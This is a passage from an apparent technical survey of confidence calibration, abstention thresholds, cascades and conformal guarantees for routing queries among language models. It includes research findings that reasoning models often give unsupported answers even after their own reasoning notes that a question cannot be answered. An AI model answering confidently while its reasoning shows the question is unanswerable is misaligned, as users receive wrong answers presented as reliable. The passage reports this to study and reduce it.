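Here σ is the logistic function again. The designer runs each model on queries with known answers and chooses the *a* and *b* that make the observed pattern of right and wrong answers most likely. Each model gets its own pair of values. Suppose the results are *a* = 4 and *b* = −3.2 for the small model, and *a* = 5 and *b* = −2.5 for the large one:

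| Raw score | Chance the small model is right | Chance the large model is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 31% | 62% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 60% | 88% |

With a raw threshold of 0.7 for both models, the system would return small-model answers that are right half the time and reject large-model answers that are right 62% of the time. After scaling, it can use one threshold for both. A 60% chance of being right corresponds to a raw score of about 0.90 from the small model and 0.58 from the large one.

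Even a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones well can need scaling. When Chuang and colleagues tested five signals with Mistral 7B on MMLU, Self-REF had the worst calibration error (0.369) but needed the fewest escalations (70% of queries). Its scores ranked answers usefully but were poor estimates of probability, a problem Platt scaling is designed to correct.

Platt scaling can't improve how a model's scores rank its answers. As long as the slope *a* is positive, the model's answer with the highest raw score still gets the highest probability. If a model states 0.95 for every answer, Platt scaling converts each score to the model's overall accuracy, which is well calibrated but doesn't help in deciding which answers to escalate. Likewise, if right and wrong answers both have zero entropy, they get the same probability.

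The relationship between score and accuracy can also vary by type of query. In tests by Pishehvar and colleagues, low token probabilities were associated with errors on GSM8K but weakly associated with right answers on the arithmetic problems. A curve fitted to the arithmetic results would probably slope the wrong way for GSM8K. The designer should therefore fit the curves to queries that resemble the product's real traffic and refit them whenever a provider updates a model.

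### How often current models guess

Models differ widely in how often they decline a question that they can't answer correctly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The original version had 6,000 difficult factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The models had no search tools and were instructed to answer only if confident, because no answer was better than a wrong one.

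The test's "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted).

A rate of 59% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it failed to get right. This formula excludes right answers, so the share of the model's answers that are wrong can be much lower.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which removed questions that had become too easy. The firm's article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates on this version of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the last two at maximum effort. Its November article, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort.

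A low rate can come with fewer right answers. The published scores imply roughly these results per hundred questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |

Which model is best depends on the costs of an error and of declining to answer. Suppose declining costs $2, partly right answers count as declined, and the price of the models is left out. If an error costs $5, the average cost per question is about $0.98 for Carbon, $1.10 for Argon and $1.21 for Opus. If an error costs $1, Opus has the lowest average cost at $0.52, and Argon's is $1.02. The hallucination rate alone is a poor way to choose, since a model that never answered would have a rate of zero.

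Rates can also change a lot between versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra on the earlier set of questions. On the newer set, it rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. A system that relies on a model to say "I don't know" could therefore return more wrong answers after an apparent upgrade.

### Training models to abstain

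*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models abstain when they should, including on questions with no answer. Li and Gu (2026) report in *AbstentionOPSD* that models trained to reason at length are worse at this than ordinary instruction-tuned models. They argue that this training mostly rewards a final answer, so the models learn to give one even when the question lacks a necessary fact.

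A model's written reasoning often describes what is wrong with a question before the model answers. Li and Gu tested Qwen3-4B, a small open reasoning model, on 404 unanswerable questions. In nearly four fifths of cases, the reasoning explicitly described what was wrong with the question. In 43% of those cases, the model still gave an unsupported answer.

One training method uses a single question about the price of a payphone call, which is unanswerable because it leaves out the initial rate per minute. One copy of the model is told to abstain if the question is unanswerable. The copy being trained doesn't get this instruction. At each step it writes 32 attempts, and training moves its next-token probabilities closer to those of the instructed copy. After ten steps, it no longer needs the instruction to abstain.

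The results for Qwen3-4B were:

| Version | Right on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.6% | 47.0% |
| With the instruction in the prompt | 90.3% | 74.8% |
| After training on one question | 87.1% | 86.1% |

The trained model also declined 3.2% of the answerable questions, while the original declined none. If all failures count equally, training beats the instruction only when more than about 22% of queries are unanswerable. Over half of Li and Gu's test questions were unanswerable, which is likely a much higher share than in most products, so adding the instruction is a sensible first step. For Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model they tested, the instruction did better overall even on their test, scoring 75.5% against 73.1% for training.

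The method is also of limited use for the treaty question, which has a correct answer that the models may get wrong. Li and Gu note that the method needs a model that already responds to an instruction to abstain. If the instructed copy also answers 15% with high confidence, the other copy has nothing to learn from it.

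## Estimating the chance that every model will fail

The methods so far estimate each model's chance of success separately. To know whether a query is worth escalating, a system also needs the chance that every model in the pool will fail. In the original treaty example, the small, medium and large models fail with probabilities of 0.80, 0.65 and 0.70. Multiplying these gives 0.36, so it looks as if at least one model would be right about 64% of the time.

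That calculation is correct only if the models fail independently. If they tend to fail on the same queries, the chance that all three fail is higher. It could be as high as 0.65, the medium model's own failure rate. The chance that at least one model is right would then be only 35%, so paying for all three would be no better than using the medium model alone.

### Hard queries defeat models together

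Suppose a product receives equal numbers of easy, medium and hard queries, and two models fail independently at each level of difficulty (the figures are invented):

| Difficulty | Small model fails | Large model fails | Both fail | Small fails, large succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5% | 1% | 0.05% | 5% |
| Medium | 70% | 30% | 21% | 49% |
| Hard | 99% | 95% | 94% | 5% |
| All queries | 58% | 42% | 38% | 20% |

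One model fails on 58% of queries and the other on 42%. Both fail on 38%, but multiplying the two rates predicts only 24%. The estimate is too low because it treats every query as if it were average, while most joint failures are hard queries, on which both models almost always fail.

Pishehvar and colleagues found a similar pattern in the results of their small and large models on 250 GSM8K problems:

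| | Large model right | Large model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model right | 28.4% | 8.8% | 37.2% |
| Small model wrong | 20.0% | 42.8% | 62.8% |
| Total | 48.4% | 51.6% | 100% |

If the two models had failed independently, both would have failed on 32.4% of the problems, but both failed on 42.8%. The large model failed on 24% of the problems that the small model got right and on 68% of those that the small model got wrong. Both models had to finish within 256 tokens, which may have cut off long solutions and added to the joint failures.

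The error from multiplying failure rates grows with the number of models. The next table adds the researchers' artificial arithmetic problems, the competition mathematics problems on which Yang and colleagues ran one model in four ways, and the tool-calling queries that Agarwal and colleagues used to test Switchcraft. The last column gives the lowest failure rate of any single model or method. The rate at which they all fail together can't be higher than this.

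| Test | Models or methods | Joint failure if independent | Observed joint failure | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2 | 32.4% | 42.8% | 51.6% |
| Artificial arithmetic | 2 | 21% | 32% | 34% |
| Competition mathematics | 4 | 0.15% | 7.3% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls | 8 | 0.01% | 14.3% | 24.4% |

Multiplying the eight models' failure rates predicts that all of them will fail on about one of the 9,746 tool-calling queries. They all failed on 1,393. The estimate is still far too low when the queries are separated by source. On the 2,559 queries from FunReason-MT, a dataset of difficult multi-step tasks, multiplication predicts about eight joint failures, but there were about 610.

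Pishehvar and colleagues also tried PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. In a small preliminary sample, both models failed on 72% of the questions, and the small model never succeeded where the large one failed. Neither model had learned the facts needed for most of the questions, so the researchers concluded that PopQA called for a search tool instead of escalation.

### Models from different developers

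Using models from several developers does not necessarily prevent shared failures. Six of Switchcraft's eight models come from OpenAI, one from Moonshot AI (Kimi-K2.5) and one from Alibaba (Qwen-3.5-9B), and the published failure rates show that failures overlap across these companies' models.

The best OpenAI model failed on 24.4% of queries, so all six OpenAI models can't have failed together on more than that. Qwen failed on 35.1%. If Qwen's failures were unrelated to OpenAI's, all seven models would fail together on at most 0.244 × 0.351 = 8.6% of queries, and adding Kimi could only lower this. The observed rate of joint failure, 14.3%, is well above that limit.

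Agarwal and colleagues later tested two newer models, GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, which also failed most of the queries that all eight original models had failed. Luna was right on 73.7% of all the queries, but on fewer than 4% of those. Adding both models to the pool would have reduced the number of queries that every model failed only from 1,393 to about 1,336.

Flaws in the tests probably cause some of this overlap. Some answer keys are faulty, and 98 of 745 records in one part of the tool-calling data had a file error that stopped every model before its first call. A router trained on such records may learn to decline queries that its models can answer.

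### Three questions about an uncertain answer

When a small model seems unsure, a system might ask three different questions:

- Is the small model wrong?
- Would escalation fix the answer, meaning that the small model is wrong and the large one is right?
- Will the large model fail?

Pishehvar and colleagues tested how well each question can be answered from the small model's semantic entropy. They compared semantic entropy with a simple measure of difficulty, the number of calculation steps in the reference solution, which a live system wouldn't have.

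| Question | Problems where the answer is yes | AUROC of semantic entropy | AUROC of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the small model wrong? | 62.8% | 0.871 | 0.649 |
| Would escalation fix the answer? | 20.0% | 0.734 | 0.522 |
| Will the large model fail? | 51.6% | 0.639 | 0.633 |

For the first question, the AUROC compares each of the 157 problems that the small model got wrong with each of the 93 that it got right. Entropy is higher for the wrong answer in 87.1% of these pairs, counting ties as half. For the second question, the AUROC uses the same entropy scores but compares each problem that escalation would fix with each one that it wouldn't.

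Semantic entropy is good at detecting the small model's errors because it measures how much that model's answers disagree with each other. It contains no direct information about the large model, so it predicts that model's failures only because some problems are hard for both. Here it predicted them about as well as the number of steps in the solution did.

Difficulty is least useful for predicting when escalation will help, because escalation helps most on queries of medium difficulty. In the invented example, the small model fails and the large model succeeds on 5% of easy queries, 49% of medium ones and 5% of hard ones. The small model usually answers easy queries correctly, while hard queries usually defeat even the large model. Escalating the hardest queries first therefore sends the large model many that it can't answer either. This explains why difficulty scored only 0.522 on the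 second question, barely better than chance.

Entropy has a milder version of the same problem, since the small model's entropy can be equally high on a medium query and a hard one. Even if a system could identify every error by the small GSM8K model, escalation would fix only 32% of them. If the large model cost 10 cents per query, as in the treaty example, each error fixed would cost about 31 cents.

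In a second test on 150 different GSM8K problems, entropy detected the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.863, close to the first result. Its AUROC for predicting whether escalation would help was 0.648, with a 95% interval from 0.549 to 0.743, so how well it predicts this is less certain.

The first two questions are nearly the same when stronger options fix most errors. Yang and colleagues asked a model, gpt-oss-120b, how likely its direct answers to competition mathematics problems were to be right. Its confidence predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.885, and predicted whether any of three more expensive methods would fix them with an AUROC of 0.854. Of the problems that the direct attempt got wrong, 83% were solved by at least one of those methods. A designer should therefore measure how many of the small model's errors the next model fixes before using uncertainty as a reason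 to escalate.

The same confidence score worked badly on a set of biology questions, with AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.56. All four methods failed on 22.7% of those questions, compared with 7.3% of the mathematics problems.

### Predicting the large model's failures

The large model's past results provide more direct evidence about it. Pishehvar and colleagues' lookup classifier used the model's results on similar past problems to predict whether it would succeed. The classifier's AUROC was 0.908 on the artificial arithmetic problems, but 0.518 on GSM8K, about the same as guessing.

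The difference depends on whether similar questions are similarly difficult. In the arithmetic set, longer numbers and more operations make a problem harder, and both are visible in the text. A problem's difficulty had a 0.98 correlation with that of its nearest neighbors. On GSM8K, the correlation was only 0.23, because two similar stories about shopping can need very different numbers of steps. The researchers ran this check on the arithmetic data first and correctly predicted that the method would do badly on GSM8K. The check requires no new model calls if there is already a stored set of problems labeled by difficulty.

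They also trained a small classifier on a model's internal activations to predict when escalation would help. Combined with semantic entropy, it raised the AUROC from 0.733 to 0.895 on another set of arithmetic problems. The idea is promising, but the test set had only 26 problems, so the result isn't dependable. The classifier also requires access to the model's internals, which many commercial providers don't offer.

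### How Switchcraft decides to abstain

Switchcraft estimates joint failure from the query alone. It has 20 milliseconds to choose a model, so it can't draw several answers and compare them. Its decision has four steps:

1. **Estimate each model's chance of success.** A small language model called DistilBERT reads the conversation and the names of the available tools, and gives a raw score for each of the eight models. Platt scaling turns these scores into probabilities *p*₁ to *p*₈.
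2. **Estimate the chance that every model will fail.** A logistic regression combines the eight probabilities: *p*∅ = σ(*b* + *w*₁*p*₁ + … + *w*₈*p*₈). Agarwal and colleagues fit the constant *b* and the weights *w* to queries on which they know whether every model failed.
3. **Abstain if *p*∅ is at least 0.75.** The router sends the query back to the agent without calling any of the eight models.
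4. **Otherwise, choose a model.** The router picks the cheapest model whose chance of success is at least 0.90. If none qualifies, it picks the likeliest one.

The regression learns from actual joint failures, so it doesn't have to assume independence. Take the treaty question again, with invented values of 2.6 for *b* and −2, −3 and −3 for the weights of the three models. The estimate is

*p*∅ = σ(2.6 − 2 × 0.20 − 3 × 0.35 − 3 × 0.30) = σ(0.25) = 0.56,

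compared with 0.36 from multiplication.

With Switchcraft's thresholds, the system wouldn't abstain, because 0.56 is below the 0.75 threshold. No model reaches 0.90, so the system would use the medium model and return an answer with a 65% chance of being wrong. If an error costs $5 and abstaining costs $2, the system would decline the query under the expected-cost rule.

The two rules disagree because they use different probabilities. The chance that every model fails is 56%, while the chance that the best available choice fails is 65%. The first figure is more useful when the system can check answers, for example by running code against tests, because it can try one model after another and keep the first answer that passes. Without such a check, having a model that would be right helps little unless the system can tell which one it is. On queries that exactly one of the eight models could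 answer, Switchcraft chose a wrong model or abstained 62.7% of the time.

On its main test, Switchcraft abstained on 878 queries (9.0%). These included 793 of the 1,393 impossible queries (56.9%) and 85 of the 8,353 answerable ones (1.0%), so about 90% of its abstentions were correct. The newer GPT-6 models could answer only 37 to 43 of the 878 queries, so most of these abstentions would have made sense with a more recent pool too.

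The 56.9% partly reflects the designers' requirement, when they selected the thresholds on separate data, that the router catch at least 55% of impossible queries. With a higher minimum, the router would probably catch more of them but also withhold more right answers.

### Why abstention collapsed on new data

Agarwal and colleagues kept one dataset, Glaive, entirely out of training and calibration. Switchcraft abstained on only 0.6% of Glaive's 83,814 queries and caught 2.8% of the impossible ones. About a third of its abstentions were correct. Two larger versions of the router caught 1.5% and 2.9% of the impossible queries.

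Glaive is much easier than the data used to fit the regression. All eight models succeeded on 74.1% of its queries, compared with 26.9% in the main test, and all eight failed on 6.8%, compared with 14.3%. The impossible Glaive queries probably look much like the easy ones. If DistilBERT therefore gives every model a high chance of success, the regression will not predict joint failure, and *p*∅ will stay below 0.75. This happened even though about a quarter of Glaive's records repeat text from one of the training datasets.

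On Glaive, Switchcraft still answered 89.2% of queries correctly, slightly more than the best single model, at about a seventh of that model's cost. A product team that monitored only accuracy and cost would miss that the router was returning wrong answers to nearly all the impossible queries.

The researchers propose recalibrating the abstention threshold on a small labeled sample of the new queries, without retraining DistilBERT. If impossible queries now score around 0.4 instead of 0.8, for example, a lower threshold would catch them again. At Glaive's average prices, running 1,000 sample queries through all eight models would cost about $3. Producing the correct answers needed to mark the results would probably cost more. The sample would contain about 68 impossible queries, so the measured catch rate would be fairly rough.

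A new threshold helps only if impossible queries still tend to score higher than answerable ones. There is some evidence that they do. Impossible queries made up 6.8% of all Glaive queries, but about 32% of those on which Switchcraft abstained. However, Switchcraft abstained on only the few queries with the highest scores, and the researchers didn't test the recalibration. If impossible and answerable queries are mixed together at lower scores, catching more of the impossible ones will mean withholding many right answers. DistilBERT would then need training on the new kind of query.

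### Offering a language model "none" as an option

A router can also answer "none" when it expects every method to fail. Yang and colleagues gave their routers five choices: a direct attempt, self-correction, two kinds of collaboration among agents, or none. "None" was the correct choice when all four methods failed.

Recognizing these problems could save a lot of computation. A direct attempt used about 18,000 tokens on average, and the most elaborate collaboration used 622,000. But adding the option didn't make a language model a good router. With gpt-oss-120b choosing the method, the system solved 73.8% of problems and used 71,300 tokens per problem, while always using self-correction solved 78.5% with 47,600 tokens.

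The researchers also trained simpler routers on past results. For gpt-oss-120b on competition mathematics, the trained router chose "none" on 11.6% of problems, but all four methods failed on only 7.3%, so more than a third of its abstentions must have been mistakes. On one set of biology questions, it chose "none" for 16.1% when it should have done so for about 23%, so it must have missed many impossible questions.

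Srun, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPT*, compared this approach with a threshold. Their task was to send each query to one of several specialist services, or to a general service if no specialist covered the topic. Because the task is to match topics, it tests whether a router can recognize that no specialist covers a query, but not whether it can predict wrong answers.

Each specialist covered one academic subject, such as astronomy or marketing. Six language models received all the specialists' descriptions and output a specialist's name, or −1 if none fit. With 14 specialists, Llama 3.1 8B identified only 26% of off-topic queries and Qwen2.5 14B about 60%. The best language model, Qwen3 32B, did well on both off-topic and specialist queries and had an overall accuracy of 86.9%.

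Models also differed in how readily they chose −1. On a medical test with three specialists, Qwen2.5 32B rejected 99.7% of off-topic queries but sent only 49% of specialist queries to the right specialist. Llama rejected 44% of off-topic queries and sent 79% of specialist queries correctly. A designer can try to change this balance by rewriting the prompt, but the effect is hard to predict, whereas they can move a numerical threshold by a known amount.

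### Thresholds that change with the size of the pool

ADAPT uses a scoring model to rate how well a query matches each specialist's description. It then calculates the gap between the highest score and the median score. If the gap is large enough, it sends the query to the top-scoring specialist; otherwise, it sends the query to the general service.

The difficulty is that adding specialists makes a large gap more likely by accident. Suppose an off-topic query has a 5% chance of matching any one specialist misleadingly well, and these accidents are independent. With three specialists, the chance of at least one such match is 14%. With 14 specialists it is 51%. ADAPT therefore raises the threshold with the number of specialists, *K*:

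*T*(*K*) = *c*₀ + *c*₁ ln *K*.

Doubling the pool always raises the threshold by the same amount, about 0.69 × *c*₁. To find the two constants, Srun and colleagues took 100 off-topic queries and formed every group of three to eight specialists from the set of 14. For each group, they found the gap that 90% of the queries stayed below. They averaged these gaps for each group size and fitted the curve to the six averages.

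They compared this with a fixed threshold set for three specialists. The results for three scoring models with 14 specialists were:

| Scoring model | Off-topic queries rejected: fixed | Off-topic queries rejected: ADAPT | Specialist queries sent correctly: fixed | Specialist queries sent correctly: ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 32% | 72% | 73% | 68% |
| Reason-ModernColBERT | 66% | 94% | 72% | 68% |
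| Qwen3-Reranker-4B | 46% | 81% | 83% | 82% |

The fixed threshold let 34% to 68% of off-topic queries reach a specialist. Its overall accuracy was only two to five points lower than ADAPT's, because most test queries belonged to a specialist. As with Switchcraft on Glaive, most of the problem was not visible in the overall accuracy figure.

ADAPT's most accurate scoring model, Qwen3-Reranker-8B, was about four points less accurate than Qwen3 32B but roughly 30 times faster. To update its threshold for a new subject area, ADAPT needs only a sample of off-topic queries, whereas Switchcraft needs queries with known answers. On the medical test, most scoring models worked about as well with the old constants as with refitted ones. One exception was bge-large-en-v1.5, which sent about 13 percentage points fewer specialist queries to the right place with the old constants.

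Part of this lesson probably applies to a pool of models. When a router picks the highest of many rough estimates, that estimate is more likely to be too high, so a confidence threshold set for three models may be too lenient for 14. However, adding a better model can make an impossible query answerable, whereas adding an astronomy service doesn't change what a banking question is about. The right threshold for abstaining could therefore rise or fall, and the designer has to measure joint failure again whenever the pool changes. Adding a model to Switchcraft also requires retraining DistilBERT, since it scores only the eight models it was trained on.

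## Setting the thresholds for answering, escalating and abstaining

In a cascade, every model except the last needs two thresholds for its confidence scores. The model answers if the score is above the upper threshold, abstains if it is below the lower one, and escalates to the next model if it is in between.

Here are invented thresholds for the small, medium and large models, which cost 0.1, 1 and 10 cents per answer:

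| Model | Abstain below | Answer above |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Large | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The large model's threshold comes from Chow's rule, with errors at $5 and abstentions at $2. Three queries might then go through the cascade as follows:

| Query | Small model's score | Medium model's score | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is 15% of 80? | 0.97 | Not called | Small model's answer | 0.1 cents |
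| Do I file taxes in both countries if I moved in June? | 0.55 | 0.82 | Medium model's answer | 1.1 cents |
| How do two tax treaties treat my foreign pension? | 0.20 | Not called | No answer | 0.1 cents |

The cascade abstains on the pension question after one cheap attempt, which is called early abstention. If only the large model could abstain, the question would have gone through all three models, at a cost of 11.1 cents. With scores of 0.35 from the medium model and 0.30 from the large one, the user would still have received no answer.

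Abstaining early risks missing a good answer from a later model. Suppose the later models are right 90% of the time when they are confident enough to answer. Returning such an answer then has an expected error cost of $0.50, which is $1.50 less than the cost of abstaining. Calling both models costs $0.11, so it is worthwhile if the chance of getting such an answer is above about 7%. If abstaining cost only $1, the chance would have to be above 22%. The lower threshold should therefore be very low when abstaining is expensive, and can be higher when it is cheap.

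### What early abstention saves

Zellinger and colleagues compared early abstention with abstention by the last model alone, using 16 two-model cascades on six tests. They chose the thresholds on about 300 labeled queries per test and measured the results on about 1,000 others. The table shows the average changes, including the change in the cascade loss, which combines errors, cost and abstentions:

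| Test | Cascade loss | Cost | Errors | Abstentions, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −1.2% | −4.1% | −6.8% | +3.7 |
| MedMCQA (medical exams) | −1.9% | −11.1% | −1.6% | +2.2 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | −3.2% | −15.2% | −3.2% | +3.0 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | +2.0% | −7.5% | −1.4% | +2.0 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −1.7% | −19.7% | −2.4% | +2.5 |
| XSum (news summaries) | −7.3% | −20.3% | −14.6% | +11.0 |
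| Average | −2.2% | −13.0% | −5.0% | +4.1 |

The 5.0% fall in errors is relative, from an average error rate of 13.7% to 13.0%. If that rate is a share of all queries, as in the cascade loss, then for every 1,000 queries the cascades returned about seven fewer wrong answers and 34 fewer right ones. That is a poor trade unless the 13% cost saving matters a lot. Zellinger and colleagues found that the benefits were concentrated where users care about cost and don't mind abstentions much. The average improvement in cascade loss also depends heavily on XSum, and is only 1.2% without it.

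In some cases early abstention raised the loss, by 16.9% when GPT-4o mini escalated to GPT-4o on TriviaQA and by 11.8% when a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model escalated to the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on GSM8K. A designer can switch early abstention off by setting the early lower threshold to zero, so with ideal thresholds it would never raise the loss. These increases must therefore come from the way the thresholds were chosen, and 300 labeled queries may be too few to set an extra threshold reliably.

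The models (Llama 3, Qwen2.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) all date from 2024, so the exact savings may not apply to current models. The reason for the savings probably still applies, since newer small and large models still tend to fail on the same queries.

### The forerunner, HCMA

The two-threshold design comes from *Efficiently Deploying LLMs with Controlled Risk* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2024), which calls it "hierarchical chains with multi-level abstention" (HCMA). Zellinger and Thomson tested chains of Llama 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on MMLU. The full chain matched the largest model's trade-off between errors and abstentions but cost less than $3 per million tokens on average, compared with $5 for the largest model alone. In a two-model chain, early abstention cut cost by 7% and waiting time by 6%.

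HCMA also spreads out scores that bunch up near 1. A language model may give most of its answers a probability between 0.9 and 0.999, which leaves little room for thresholds. Before applying Platt scaling, HCMA transforms each probability *p* into log(1/(1 − *p*)). This turns 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 into about 2.3, 4.6 and 6.9, which are evenly spaced. With only 50 labeled examples, the transformation reduced the smallest Llama model's calibration error from 0.111 to 0.066.

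Good thresholds are harder to find for longer chains of models. A chain of *k* models has 2*k* − 1 thresholds, so three models need five. Zellinger and Thomson tried more than 50 million combinations for their three-model chain. The later study replaced this search with a statistical model of how the confidence scores vary together and an optimizer that adjusts all the thresholds at once.

### Checking whether a target is possible

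Many designers would rather set a limit on errors than put a price on them. For example, they might want no more than 10% of the returned answers to be wrong. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a quick way to check what such a limit requires. If the system would be wrong on a share μ of queries when it answers everything, and the limit is α, it must abstain on at least

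(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them. Suppose the system gets 60 out of 100 queries right. Even with a perfect confidence score, it can return those 60 right answers and at most six wrong ones before the error rate exceeds 10%. It therefore has to withhold about a third of its answers.

The best single model in the Switchcraft tests failed on 24.4% of queries, so it would have to abstain on at least 16% to keep errors below 10% of the queries it answers. Choosing the best of the eight models for every query would lower that minimum to about 5%. Real confidence scores are imperfect, so the actual abstention rate will be higher. If that rate is too high for the product, adjusting the thresholds won't help, and the product will need better models or a looser error limit.

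### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

If you test different thresholds on labeled queries and keep the one that answers the most queries within a limit, that threshold may have met the limit by chance and may exceed it on new queries. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) points out that ordinary acceptance thresholds don't generally control the error rate among accepted answers. Kotte found that such rules exceeded their limits in 7.5% to 12.5% of the settings tested.

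Conformal calibration adds a safety margin to the thresholds to allow for chance variation in the data used to set them. That data is a set of labeled queries that were not used to train the models or the router. The method assumes only that new queries come from the same source, so its guarantee holds even if the scores are badly calibrated, though poor scores make the system more cautious or more expensive.

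Hao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *RACER*, apply this to routing. RACER chooses a set of models for each query and combines their answers by voting. It adds an imaginary "null" model to the pool, which counts as correct when every real model fails. Every query therefore has at least one correct option. RACER works in four steps:

1. A router gives each real model a score from the query alone. The null model's score is 1 minus the highest of these.
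2. The set includes every option for which 1 minus the score is at most a threshold λ.
3. On each calibration query, RACER records a miss if the set contains no correct option.
4. It chooses the smallest λ for which (misses + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α, where *n* is the number of calibration queries.

With 99 calibration queries and a 10% limit, at most nine misses are allowed, since (9 + 1)/100 = 0.10 and a tenth miss would give 0.11. For each query, the designer finds the smallest λ that would have included a correct option, then sorts the 99 values in ascending order and takes the 90th.

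The extra 1 accounts for the new query. If that query is a miss, there are at most ten misses among the 100 queries. The new query is equally likely to be any of the 100, so its chance of being a miss is at most 10%.

In tests with seven open models on four benchmarks, the miss rate at a 10% limit was between 9.3% and 10.1%, as the theory predicts.

### What RACER's guarantee leaves open

The 10% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over queries. When a particular set of 99 queries is unusually easy, the threshold will be too loose. If the scores have no ties, the true miss rate will be above 10% after about 46% of calibrations, but rarely above 16%.

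A more serious gap concerns impossible queries. Take the treaty question again, with router scores of 0.20, 0.35 and 0.30, and suppose λ is 0.70:

| Option | Router score | 1 − score | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.20 | 0.80 | No |
| Medium model | 0.35 | 0.65 | Yes |
| Large model | 0.30 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Null model | 0.65 | 0.35 | Yes |

If all three real models would fail, the null model is the correct option. The set includes it, so RACER counts the query as a success. But RACER abstains only when the set contains no real model. This set also contains the medium and large models, so RACER calls both, combines their answers and returns a wrong answer.

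A stricter limit makes this more likely. Lowering α from 10% to 5% raises λ, which adds more real models to the set, so RACER abstains less often. Hao and colleagues don't report how many of its abstentions were correct or how many impossible queries it caught.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the final answer, which is chosen by vote. If one model in the set is right and two others agree on the same wrong answer, the set counts as a success but the user gets the wrong answer. On CMMLU, a Chinese test covering 67 subjects, the researchers chose the limit, usually between 5% and 10%, that gave the best accuracy. The final answers were still right only about half the time.

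### CP-Router and Conformal Cascade

*CP-Router* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) builds sets of answers instead of sets of models to choose between an ordinary model and a reasoning model on multiple-choice questions. The ordinary model assigns a probability to each option, and the router keeps the options whose probability meets a threshold determined by conformal calibration. The router accepts the ordinary model's answer if one option remains and passes the question to the reasoning model if several do.

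With a 5% error level, the set contains the right answer for at least 95% of questions on average. But the accepted answers, which come from sets with a single option, can be wrong more than 5% of the time. If only 20 of 100 questions produce a single option and all five misses are among them, a quarter of the accepted answers are wrong.

CP-Router selects the error level that best spreads out the set sizes on the test questions themselves, so the designer can't choose it directly. The level therefore reflects how the questions divide between the two models rather than how much harm an error would do.

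CP-Router never abstains. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5 14B got 25.2% right and a reasoning model of the same size got 44.0%. CP-Router got 44.7% right with about 8% fewer tokens than the reasoning model, but it returned wrong answers to more than half the questions.

*Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) extends the method to any number of models. Each model answers several times, and the calibrated set contains the answers that came up often enough. Suppose 16 attempts give A ten times, B four times, and C and D once each. If the threshold is half the attempts, the set contains only A, so the cascade returns it. If the threshold is a fifth, the set also contains B, so the cascade escalates.

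The chance that the cascade settles on a single wrong answer is at most *K*α, where *K* is the number of models and α is the error level for each. With three models, an overall limit of 10% requires an α of about 3.3%, which makes the sets larger and escalation more common.

If the last model's set still has several answers, the cascade returns the most common one without any guarantee. Dou and colleagues report that this was rare in their tests, but one would expect it on a query that is too hard for every model. If the cascade abstained instead, it would return only answers that the limit covers. The method needs a fixed list of possible answers, so it doesn't yet work for free-form text.

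### A gate that reads only the query

*Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin and Bauer, 2026), a paper from a student workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics, describes a simpler router. A small classifier reads each query and estimates whether it is safe to send to the cheap model, Mixtral-8x7B. If not, GPT-4 answers. A query is unsafe if Mixtral would get it wrong and GPT-4 would get it right. The method limits the share of unsafe queries among those sent to Mixtral, and the limit holds with 90% confidence.

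On GSM8K, with the unsafe share of queries sent to Mixtral limited to 30%, the gate sent 36.7% of queries to Mixtral, and 28.0% of those were unsafe. A threshold tuned in the ordinary way sent 59.6%, but 31.7% of those were unsafe, which exceeded the limit. On MMLU, with a limit of 20%, the gate sent 90.3% of queries to Mixtral, of which 19.1% were unsafe, and cut costs by 87%. These results come from a single split of the data.

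A query that both models would get wrong counts as safe, because GPT-4 would not have helped. Suppose Mixtral gets 40 of 100 queries wrong and GPT-4 would have answered 19 of those correctly. The unsafe rate is 19%, which is within the limit, but users receive wrong answers 40% of the time. The limit is a reasonable way to control the harm from routing, but it does not cover queries that neither model can answer.

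The four guarantees therefore cover different failures:

| Method | What it counts as a failure | Share of which queries | Can it abstain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACER | The set contains no correct option, including the null model | All queries | Yes |
| CP-Router | The set of answers leaves out the right one | All queries | No |
| Conformal Cascade | The cascade settles on a single wrong answer | All queries | No |
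| Uddin and Bauer's gate | The cheap model is wrong and GPT-4 is right | Queries sent to the cheap model | No |

### Limiting errors among the answers returned

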